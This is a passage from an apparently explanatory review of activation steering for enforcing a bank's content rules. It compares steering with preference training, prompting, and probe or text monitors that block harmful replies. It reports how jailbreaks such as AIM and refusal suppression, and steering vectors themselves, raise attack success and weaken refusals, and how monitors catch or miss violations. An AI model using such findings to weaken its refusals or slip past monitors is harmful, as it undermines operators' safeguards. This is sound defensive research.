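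| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 60 → 50 |

Nearly all the methods passed the general test. The exception was the trained vector on Qwen, which lowered the score on a knowledge test by 29 points. Safety on plain harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points across the 20 combinations of method and model. When the requests used a jailbreak, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20.

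### Why a method can pass two tests and fail the third

The control test partly tested how well the steering strengths had been tuned. Goyal and Daumé chose each strength to maximise the gap between compliance with borderline requests and compliance with harmful ones, using validation requests of the same kinds as the test requests. They did not use jailbreaks to choose the strengths.

A jailbreak moves the activation of a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie. The steering vector increases compliance in that region, so it also increases compliance with the jailbroken request.

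The logistic formula suggests a simpler explanation for some of the loss. On the larger Llama, the mean-difference vector lowered safety from 97% to 93% on plain requests, a fall of 0.9 in log-odds, and from 55% to 27% on jailbroken requests, a fall of 1.2. The vector therefore had a similar effect on log-odds in both cases, but the percentage fell further on jailbroken requests because they started near 50%, where a given change in log-odds moves the percentage more. This calculation is rough because it treats average safety scores as probabilities. The explanation also doesn't fit Gemma, where safety rose on plain requests and fell on jailbroken ones.

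The problem also appears in the second task, which involves neither refusals nor attacks. Steering was meant to make a model follow a supplied document that contradicts what the model learned in training. The related behaviour was answering correctly without any document. In the robustness test, the model was given a document on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, a question about who won a championship in 1994 might come with a document about the 1996 winner.

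Steering raised the share of answers that followed the relevant document by 8 to 27 percentage points, and changed accuracy without a document by at most 7 points. When the model was given a distracting document, steering lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points. On Gemma, steering with the mean difference lowered it from 14% to 1%. A bank that steers its assistant to trust the bank's own documents might therefore get wrong answers when the assistant is given an outdated one, such as a list of last year's interest rates.

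### How far the side effects spread

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), first released as *SteeringControl*, measured side effects across many more behaviours. Its benchmark combines 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgment. The social behaviours are sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation.

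They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the methods remove a direction from the activations and three add one. Each experiment steered one of five behaviours, making the model more willing to answer harmful requests or reducing one of two kinds of hallucination or one of two kinds of bias. The researchers then measured the change in every other area, which they call entanglement:

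entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

where n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Suppose that steering leaves nine of the bank's other rules unchanged and lowers compliance with a tenth by 30 points. Entanglement is then √(900/10), or about 9.5 points. It would be the same if compliance with the tenth rule had risen by 30 points, or if compliance with all ten had changed by 9.5. The measure is useful for comparing methods, but an operator also needs the largest loss on any single rule.

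Average entanglement was highest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgment, at over 10% on Llama and around 5% on the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. Individual losses reached 76% in social behaviours. The usual check for side effects, a knowledge or mathematics test, would therefore have missed the worst ones.

Side effects often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering Llama to answer harmful requests also made it much more biased and less moral, while Qwen's bias and morality changed very little. The bank therefore can't assume that a vector with acceptable side effects on one model will have the same effects on another.

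The study has limits as evidence about policies. Answers were at most 64 tokens long, and each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts. The harmfulness experiments also steered towards breaking a rule, which is the opposite of what an operator wants. The hallucination and bias experiments are closer to an operator's situation, and steering had side effects there too.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers narrower behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative or admitting uncertainty. The researchers steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models and measured the effect on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance of the model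 can't explain most of these effects.

### When a vector weakens safety in general

Steering one behaviour can also make a model less safe overall. Fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples from one narrow task can make it unsafe in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* shows that steering with vectors derived from such models can have the same effect. Across six models, at most 4.3% of harmful requests received a coherent harmful answer without steering. With a vector derived from training on insecure code, the share rose to 11–58% on one benchmark and 15–62% on another. These rates were higher than those of the fine-tuned models themselves.

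Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, and the researchers stress that steering isn't inherently unsafe. For the bank, the main danger is the source of a vector, since one made from flawed examples could weaken rules unrelated to its label. Testing only for harmful answers can also mislead. At very high steering strengths, the share of harmful answers fell again only because the model stopped writing coherent text.

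More generally, steering open models for unrelated purposes has raised their compliance with harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even steering in random directions raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

### Whether overlapping directions explain the side effects

The effect of steering one behaviour on others is usually explained by overlap between their directions. Suppose that refusing to help with fraud depends on the direction w = (1, 1), and a bank adds v = (2, −1), scaled by a steering strength α, to the model's activations to stop it giving investment advice. The tendency to refuse fraud requests then changes by α(w·v) = α(2 − 1) = α. If w were (1, 2), the change would be zero, because w and v would be perpendicular.

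This account makes three predictions that researchers have tested. One is that steering one behaviour should affect another more when their directions are more similar. *Forecasting Side Effects* found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. Low similarity to the refusal direction was not evidence that a vector left refusal unchanged.

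Other work suggests that similarity matters more. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links changes in jailbreak success to interference with refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report that in the *Safety Pitfalls* study, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much that vector reduced safety. *Safety Pitfalls* and *Forecasting Side Effects* may have reached different results because the first used jailbreaks, whereas the second mostly used ordinary prompts and a much wider range of behaviours.

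Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects on each other, 18% to 26% also had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Neither overlap nor any other measure of similarity between two vectors can predict this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions (for overlap, v·w = w·v).

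Finally, if a vector's overlap with the refusal direction causes the side effect, removing that overlap should remove the effect. Li and Kasneci tested this with vectors for three traits: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The vectors raised the average success rate of jailbreaks by 10.5 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the overlap undid 45% of the increase on one model but only 13% and 15% on the other two.

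Simple overlap is therefore at best part of the explanation. Two directions that are perpendicular at the layer where the engineer adds the vector can still interact in later layers. *Forecasting Side Effects* found that a shift between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation in its results. So a vector might affect compliance with a rule about explaining risks simply by making answers shorter.

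### Whether an effect belongs to the intended vector

Steering can also change the target behaviour simply because it disturbs the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, test for this by comparing how far a steering vector and other directions move the target behaviour when they all disturb the model equally. They adjust each direction's strength until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

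The main experiment steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a mean-difference vector and compared its effect with those of three sets of 320 comparison directions. For each set, the table gives the 95th percentile of the effects as a share of the mean-difference vector's effect.

| Comparison directions | 95% had an effect below | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine with the real vector of 0.5 or more |
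|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 91% | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Rebuilt from the same pairs, with wanted and unwanted answers swapped at random | 97% | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The vector clearly beat random directions, which had 26.5% of its effect on average. It failed the stricter comparison with the rebuilt directions, where Luo and colleagues required significance at the 1% level. This failure shows that beating random directions is weak evidence that a vector is the right one, since directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect. It doesn't show that the vector is meaningless, because many of the rebuilt directions, including all four that beat it, pointed roughly the same way.

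The full test also requires a good result on the questions where steering works worst. The real vector failed this part against all three sets. It moved the score gap the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. The researchers don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof. A vector for switching from English to French passed the whole test on two models, so passing is possible.

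A second test is easier for an operator to copy. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct the user who is wrong without contradicting the user who is right. They tested two models, scoring each in two ways, and the score for correcting a wrong user rose in all four cases. In three of them, the score for agreeing with a correct user fell, which suggests that the vector made the model more inclined to disagree whether or not the user was right.

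When human raters judged written answers, DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed both parts and Qwen did not, although Qwen had the only good result on answer scores. The bank could use the same design to check whether a vector makes its assistant decline to give advice or just makes it less cooperative.

### How much constrained and conditional variants help

Li and Kasneci's own method is the strongest reply to the evidence on side effects. They search for a direction r, of length 1, and remove it from the steering vector:

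v* = v − (r·v)r

If v = (2, −1) and r = (0, 1), then v* = (2, 0). The search chooses r to keep the model refusing harmful requests, subject to two constraints: the intended effect must stay close to the original, and the model must not refuse more permitted requests than it does without steering. The method is called CAST but is unrelated to Conditional Activation Steering. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent, with the worst case in brackets.

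| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Li and Kasneci report that the intended effects held, with little change in over-refusal, in tests that included three attacks absent from the training data. However, the search isn't guaranteed to meet its constraints exactly, and on Llama the worst case was still higher than without steering.

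The method works because the part of the vector that weakens safety contributes little to traits such as self-awareness. That may not be true when the target is refusal itself. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments on over-refusal, steering with the mean difference caused a loss of 15–28 points under jailbreaks, and partial orthogonalisation reduced this only modestly, to 9–25 points. Including justified refusals in the training examples had no consistent effect.

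Conditional steering limits side effects by leaving most messages unsteered. Siu and colleagues normally discard any vector that changes the model's predictions too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering without the filter was just as effective at changing harmfulness and brought entanglement back close to the filtered level on all three models. It also reduced hallucination, by 54.5% on one set of questions for Gemma.

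Conditional steering did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set the threshold, so the condition was met too often. Even with a condition, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. A condition also can't protect compliance with other rules when a message triggers steering. If a customer asks for investment advice and someone else's account balance in one message, the vector for the first request is still active while the model handles the second.

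### What to measure before switching steering on

An operator with several rules needs a table with a row for each steering setting it plans to use and a column for each rule. The rows should include combinations of vectors as well as single ones. For each rule, the operator would have to test plain requests that the rule covers, adversarial versions of those requests, and permitted questions that resemble them.

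The number of comparisons grows quickly. Suppose the bank has twelve rules and steers for three of them. Three vectors can be active in seven combinations, which gives 7 × 12 × 3 = 252 comparisons. At 2,300 answers per condition, enough to detect a rise in violations from 1% to 2%, the bank would need about 660,000 answers, including the unsteered ones. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 13 would appear to show side effects even if steering had none. The bank would therefore have to correct for the number of comparisons or repeat those that appeared to show side effects.

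Forecasting can help decide what to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests. *Forecasting Side Effects* describes a method that uses only runs of the unsteered model. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicts whether a flagged behaviour will increase or decrease.

The bank should also decide in advance how large a rise in violations it will accept for each rule. If violations of any rule rise by more than its limit, an engineer can lower the steering strength, remove part of the vector or narrow the condition, and then repeat the affected comparisons.

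## Steering compared with training, prompting and monitoring

A bank that finds steering has too many side effects could use a more established control: training the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, writing the rule into the system prompt, or checking each reply before the customer sees it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares steering with training, and probes with text monitors, on shared data and tests. It doesn't test prompting, for which the best evidence comes from benchmarks of concepts and formatting instructions.

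### Preference training and steering on the same data

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. In the version that Guan and colleagues used, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −ln σ(βm), where m = ln(π(safe)/π₀(safe)) − ln(π(unsafe)/π₀(unsafe))

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, m is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. Unlike a constant vector, the new weights can respond differently to each input.

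The study set DPO against three steering methods. One was the mean difference of Panickssery and colleagues, and another used the weights of a linear probe as the direction. The third was flow-based steering, a method from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*. A small neural network v reads the activation and computes a shift, the software applies part of it, and the network computes the next shift from the result:

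h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/3)·v(h_k, t_k), for three steps

T acts as the steering strength, and the network receives t_k as a measure of progress through the three steps. If v always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering.

All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe replies from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Guan and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests with two standard jailbreaks, AIM and refusal suppression, and measured over-refusal on 250 safe questions. They then fine-tuned every model on 20,000 harmless instructions and repeated the tests without redoing DPO or recomputing the vectors. The table shows average percentages across the three models before and after this fine-tuning.

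| Method | Attack success, AIM | Attack success, refusal suppression | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| Mean difference | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 |
| Probe direction | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

Before fine-tuning, DPO was far better than any of the steering methods. On Llama, neither kind of attack succeeded against it, and over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. With 313 attempts for each kind of attack, though, the true success rate could still be about 1%. DPO's higher average over-refusal comes almost entirely from the smallest model, where it rose from 47.6% to 69.2%.

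Flow-based steering also lowered the smallest model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.6% to 43.2%. The other two models' scores changed by a point or less. DPO lowered the average MMLU score by 0.6 points, and neither method had much effect on school mathematics scores.

The two simple vectors had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence against simple vectors in general. Guan and colleagues scaled both to length 1 and added them at a strength of 1, which is probably a small shift for models of this kind. When they later tried strengths up to 4, the mean-difference vector lowered attack success from 60.6% to 51.4% at one layer of the small Qwen, and the trend had not levelled off. At one layer of Llama, the vector raised attack success from 38.8% to 61.8% and lowered over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%, so it made the model more willing to answer both harmful and harmless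 requests. This may be because the vector was computed from the last tokens of finished safe and unsafe replies, which need not differ in the decision to refuse.

A stronger or better-made vector, like one of Lee and colleagues' refusal vectors, would probably have narrowed DPO's lead in attack success. Without a condition on when to apply it, though, it would probably also have made the models refuse many permitted questions.

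The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each reply gave usable help with the harmful request. One author checked 624 replies without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 98.6% of them. The model labelled 6 of 258 safe replies (2.3%) as harmful, so a measured rate of 2% or 3% is about the same as its error rate on safe replies. Errors of this size don't undermine the comparison with the unprotected models.

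### How long the protection lasts

DPO lost more of its effect than the steering methods did when the model changed. On AIM, attack success rose by an average of 41 percentage points against DPO and 29 against flow-based steering, although the rate was still lower for DPO. On refusal suppression, however, flow-based steering lost slightly more of its effect than DPO did.

These averages combine very different results. Fine-tuning raised AIM's success rate against DPO to only 2.9% on Llama, but from 6.7% to 86.9% on the larger Qwen. It also raised the rate for the same Qwen model without protection from 23.3% to 96.2%, so DPO's advantage nearly disappeared. With flow-based steering, the rate ended at 92.7%. Operators who fine-tune a model on their own documents after safety training can therefore lose most of that training's effect, even if the documents contain no harmful examples.

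How well the steering vectors held up after fine-tuning depended on the layer where the researchers applied them. With flow-based steering on Llama, attacks initially succeeded 7.7% of the time at layer 8 and 15.3% at layer 16. After fine-tuning, they succeeded 71.2% of the time at layer 8 and 9.9% at layer 16. Choosing a layer by the usual test, before fine-tuning, would therefore have favored layer 8.

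A bank could repeat either procedure after an update, though this is easier with a simple vector, which takes minutes to compute, than with DPO. The study tests only what happens if the bank repeats neither.

### How many examples each method needs

One argument for steering is that it needs little data. Guan and colleagues tested this on the small Qwen model, using the refusal suppression attack and a filtered dataset in which each request has one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe reply. Without protection, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time.

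| Pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 34.6% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% | 34.3% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Flow-based steering outperforms DPO up to about 500 pairs, but it levels off at a rate that no operator would accept. DPO keeps improving, although the larger sets also gave it more training steps. Quality mattered as much as quantity. With 63,094 unfiltered pairs, DPO's rate was 9.9%, far worse than with the 5,406 filtered ones. A bank would therefore do better to spend its budget on a few thousand carefully matched pairs than to use steering to avoid preparing them. With only 200 pairs, flow-based steering helps more than DPO, but neither comes close to enforcing the rule.

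### Whether training on one kind of harm stays there

The researchers also trained each method on one area of harm and tested it on others. These figures are percentages for DPO on Llama under refusal suppression, each averaged over three runs.

| Tested on | No training | Trained on general safety | Trained on cybercrime | Trained on physical harm | Trained on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
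| General safety | 37.3 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Cybercrime | 61.2 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 24.9 | 35.8 |
| Physical harm | 40.0 | 14.7 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Toxicity | 13.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Training on toxicity protected against physical harm about as well as training on physical harm did. Training on cybercrime protected against cybercrime less well than training on any other area did, probably in part because only 787 pairs were available, compared with 1,500 for the other areas. Flow-based steering transferred less. When trained on general safety data, it lowered attack success from 37.3% to 22.2% on general safety and from 61.2% to 48.3% on cybercrime. On the larger Qwen, flow-based steering trained on cybercrime raised attack success on cybercrime from 37.3% to 42.8%.

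Broad transfer helps an operator who wants a generally safer model. It is less suitable for a narrow rule, because DPO seems to have taught Llama to refuse harm in general rather than one defined category. At the bank, the same kind of transfer could make the model refuse questions about what a fund is, and an over-refusal test that uses general safe questions, like the one in this study, wouldn't detect it.

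### Prompting on a benchmark of concepts

A system prompt needs no pairs at all. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, each with a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The task is to work the concept into an answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

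score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore scores 0 if it steers toward the concept so strongly that the answer stops making sense.

Prompting averaged 0.894 over two sizes of Gemma 2, and the fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. ReFT-r1, a trained steering method that the researchers introduced, scored 0.543. Steering with the mean difference in activations scored 0.239, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Prompting improved most with model size, from about 0.7 with 2 billion parameters to nearly 1.1 with 9 billion. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction.

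The methods ranked differently when the same benchmark tested how well they detect a concept in a text. The mean difference did best, slightly ahead of prompting a language model to judge. This fits Torop and colleagues' finding that a direction can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest why constant vectors do so much worse than prompts. They ran models on the same text with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a constant vector shifts them equally at every token. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate the prompt by varying its strength with the activation at each token. They report that the best versions of this method compare favourably with prompting.

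Other researchers have also narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score of sparse autoencoders by choosing features for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought their score close to that of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which used a slightly different procedure, a trained shift of the activations scored 0.867 on the smaller Gemma model, and LoRA scored 0.914.

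Jin and colleagues claim that their network, FLAS, is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently. FLAS takes a description of the concept as input, so it can steer towards concepts it wasn't trained on. On such concepts it scored 1.015 with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the larger Gemma it led by only 0.022, and *DIAL* reports a rerun of both methods in which prompting scored higher.

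| Scores on Gemma 2 9B, new concepts | Prompting | FLAS | DIAL | Prompting with DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1.091 | 1.113 | – | – |
| *DIAL* | 1.060 | 0.987 | 1.036 | 1.218 |

The best single methods therefore score roughly the same on this model. For comparison, Jin and colleagues' 95% interval for FLAS on the smaller model extends about 0.05 either side of the score. Prompting's score is fairly stable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) got 1.079 with its own prompts. So the original ranking no longer holds for the best trained methods, but it still holds for simple vectors, which none of these studies has brought close to prompting's score.

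Steering has also become less simple as it has improved. FLAS adds 255 million parameters to the larger Gemma and was trained on examples of about 16,000 concepts. That is a serious training project, though the same network is then used for every concept. The bank would be relying on the network having learned enough from other concepts to handle investment advice.

AxBench also measures something different from compliance with a content policy. It rewards a model for including a concept in its answer, whereas a policy usually requires a model to leave something out in some cases but not others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark because its concepts are often fine-grained features that are not organised by subject, and its prompts were not designed to test those particular concepts.

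### Instructions that a program can check

Formatting rules are closer to policies because an answer either obeys them or doesn't, and a program can check. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for such rules in four small models. They took the activation for a request with an instruction such as "answer in lowercase", subtracted the activation for the same request without the instruction, and averaged the differences over many requests. They tested the vectors on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can verify.

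With no instruction in the prompt, the models met the format rules by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised compliance to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, compliance was between 60% and 90%. Adding steering to the written instruction noticeably helped two of the four models, and the improvement was statistically significant for one, Phi-3. Steering also made Phi-3 more likely to keep its answers within a limit of one to five sentences when the prompt already stated the limit.

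The results on forbidden words are the most useful for a bank. Stolfo and colleagues first made a vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction not to use a certain word. When they translated this vector into token scores, it favoured the forbidden word, because the instruction mentioned the word and so the difference in activations contained it. They fixed this by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it, which reduced the word's use both with and without a written ban. A bank that made its vector by comparing prompts with and without "do not give investment advice" could likewise steer the model towards investment advice.

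Steering also sometimes produced repetition or nonsense, but in most cases it reduced quality about as much as adding the instruction as text did. Steering did little to improve compliance with one rule, to end with a particular sentence, probably because the sentence differed from request to request and was lost in averaging.

*DIAL* has a more ambitious aim, which is to let an operator set how strongly a model follows any written instruction. Its training target combines the model's probabilities with and without the instruction. For two possible replies, the combined log-odds are

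log-odds = b + α(p − b)

where b is the log-odds without the instruction and p with it. Suppose that the bank's assistant declines to give advice with log-odds of −2 without the rule in its prompt, or 12%, and 1 with it, or 73%. At α = 2 the log-odds are 4, or 98%. But if a customer's wording cancels the effect of the rule, p equals b, and no value of α changes anything. Amplifying an instruction in this way inherits the instruction's failures.

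The researchers trained a small network to imitate these combined probabilities by editing one layer's activations. They tested it on IFEval, with and without the instructions in the prompt, and counted a prompt as a success only if the model followed all its instructions.

| Model | No instruction | DIAL only, α = 2 | Prompting only | Both, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6% | 53.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
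| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 49.9% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 47.5% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.0% | 43.3% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8% | 57.1% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5% | 40.9% | 53.4% | 65.1% |

Steering alone performs much worse than prompting, but combining the two beats prompting alone on five of the six models. The gain is large for Ministral and small for Llama and LFM2.5. Even the best combination fails on at least one prompt in seven. Many of the test requests also appeared in training with different instructions, but the researchers report similar gains on the requests that did not. If the bank already has a good system prompt, adding a trained steering method of this kind may help, but replacing the prompt with it would be a mistake.

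The paper gives "Do not give investment advice" as an example instruction and shows sample answers at several steering strengths, but it doesn't measure compliance with it. Its tests of concepts and formats don't show how well the method would distinguish advice from explanation.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

A bank can also leave the model's answer unchanged and decide whether to show it. Guan and colleagues compared text monitors with activation probes on responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the same two jailbreak tests. The text monitors were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that they fine-tuned for the task and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter safety classifier. The four probes read the activations at layer 48 and differ only in how they combine them across tokens.

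One probe averages token scores over the whole exchange, one uses only the last token, and one learns which tokens to weight. The rolling probe averages the scores in each window of 16 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If a 320-token exchange has 16 consecutive harmful tokens that score 4 and 304 harmless ones that score −1, the overall average is −0.75, but the highest window average is 4. Averaging over the whole exchange can therefore miss a short recommendation that the rolling probe would find in a long answer.

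The first results column below shows the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random safe one. The next shows the shares of harmful responses caught and safe ones wrongly flagged, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe responses. The last three columns come from a separate test in which the monitor scored the response as the model wrote it.

| Monitor | Ranks correctly | Caught / false alarms, complete response | Caught while writing | Median point of first alarm | False alarms while writing |
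|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 98.2% | 89.6% / 3.9% | 90.8% | 29% of the way | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 97.2% | 73.7% / 2.5% | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 97.1% | 92.8% / 6.8% | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Learned-weight probe | 96.5% | 85.5% / 3.9% | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 99.5% | 92.8% / 0.2% | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.6% | 95.1% / 2.1% | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

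The monitors have similar detection rates (first column) but differ more in false alarms. On complete responses, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the text monitor wrongly flagged 1 of 483 safe responses and the probe about 33. If 1% of the bank's replies broke its rule, each monitor would catch 9,280 violations in a million replies, but the text monitor would also flag about 2,000 permitted replies and the probe about 67,000.

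While the model was writing, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses and usually flagged them almost immediately. The rolling probe was a little slower but raised the fewest false alarms, about 3 in 172 safe responses, compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard. These counts are small, and the two monitors ran at different points in the trade-off between catching harmful responses and avoiding false alarms, so neither is clearly better. An early alarm also doesn't show that the monitor responded before the harmful part began, because the researchers measured the alarm's position relative to the length of the response.

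Five of the six monitors exceeded the intended 1% of false alarms on complete responses. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds on only 51 safe responses. A single false alarm among these would already be 2%, so to stay within 1% the threshold has to lie above all 51 scores. On average, a new safe response then has a 1 in 52 chance, or 1.9%, of scoring higher than all of them, and the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. To be equally confident of a rate below 1%, an operator would need about 300 safe responses without an alarm. The small sample doesn't fully explain the excess, though. When the researchers aimed for 5%, the average probe produced 19.0% false alarms, which would be very unlikely if the 51 responses were independent. Several probably answered the same request, which makes the effective sample smaller.

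The probe's main advantage is that it takes little extra computation when it runs on the model that writes the reply, because the activations already exist. Qwen3Guard then needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The bank loses that advantage if it can't read its model's activations and has to pass each reply through a second model to get some. The rolling probe was also less accurate when the researchers used a second model, ranking 96.2% of pairs correctly for replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 88.7% for replies from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model.

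### Blocking what training misses

Monitoring can offset some of the damage that fine-tuning did to DPO. Guan and colleagues used the rolling probe to score each finished reply from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and replaced any flagged reply with a refusal. Average attack success on the two jailbreak tests fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%, or by 4 of 250 safe questions. Asking the model to rewrite flagged replies safely gave the same attack success and 12.0% over-refusal, but rewriting worked less consistently on other models.

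Blocking did almost as well with flow-based steering, reducing attack success after fine-tuning from 63.9% to 5.6%. When the researchers instead responded to an alarm by steering more strongly and regenerating the reply, the results were erratic, and attacks succeeded more often at some thresholds. Withholding the reply is therefore a better response to a detected violation than steering more strongly.

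Multiplying the failure rates of two controls does not give their combined failure rate, because they are not independent. After fine-tuning, the probe stopped 92% of the harmful replies that DPO let through. Before fine-tuning, DPO let through only 5.8%, and the probe stopped 64% of those, leaving 2.1%. If it had stopped 92%, about 0.5% would have remained. The replies that get past a well-trained model seem to be harder for the probe to catch as well.

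These results may also overstate the probe's performance. The researchers set its threshold using responses to the same two jailbreaks they tested, and no attacker adapted a prompt to the defence. The experiment also didn't demonstrate the saving in compute, because the researchers passed every reply through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen to get activations for the probe. Text monitors were similarly effective on the smallest Qwen. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, blocking with either the rolling probe or Qwen3Guard lowered attack success under AIM from 18.5% to 2.2%. Under refusal suppression, attack success fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard.

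### Comparing the controls on one written rule

Most developers would want a model to refuse all the harmful requests in Guan and colleagues' study. The models had already partly learned to refuse them, and DPO strengthened this behaviour. A bank's rule against individual investment advice requires a model to withhold help that it would normally give. DPO might need more pairs to teach that, and a steering vector might have less existing behaviour to amplify. Qwen3Guard would be of little use because it looks for general harm. The bank would have to fine-tune a text monitor or train a probe on its own labels, and Guan and colleagues used 20,000 labelled examples for each.

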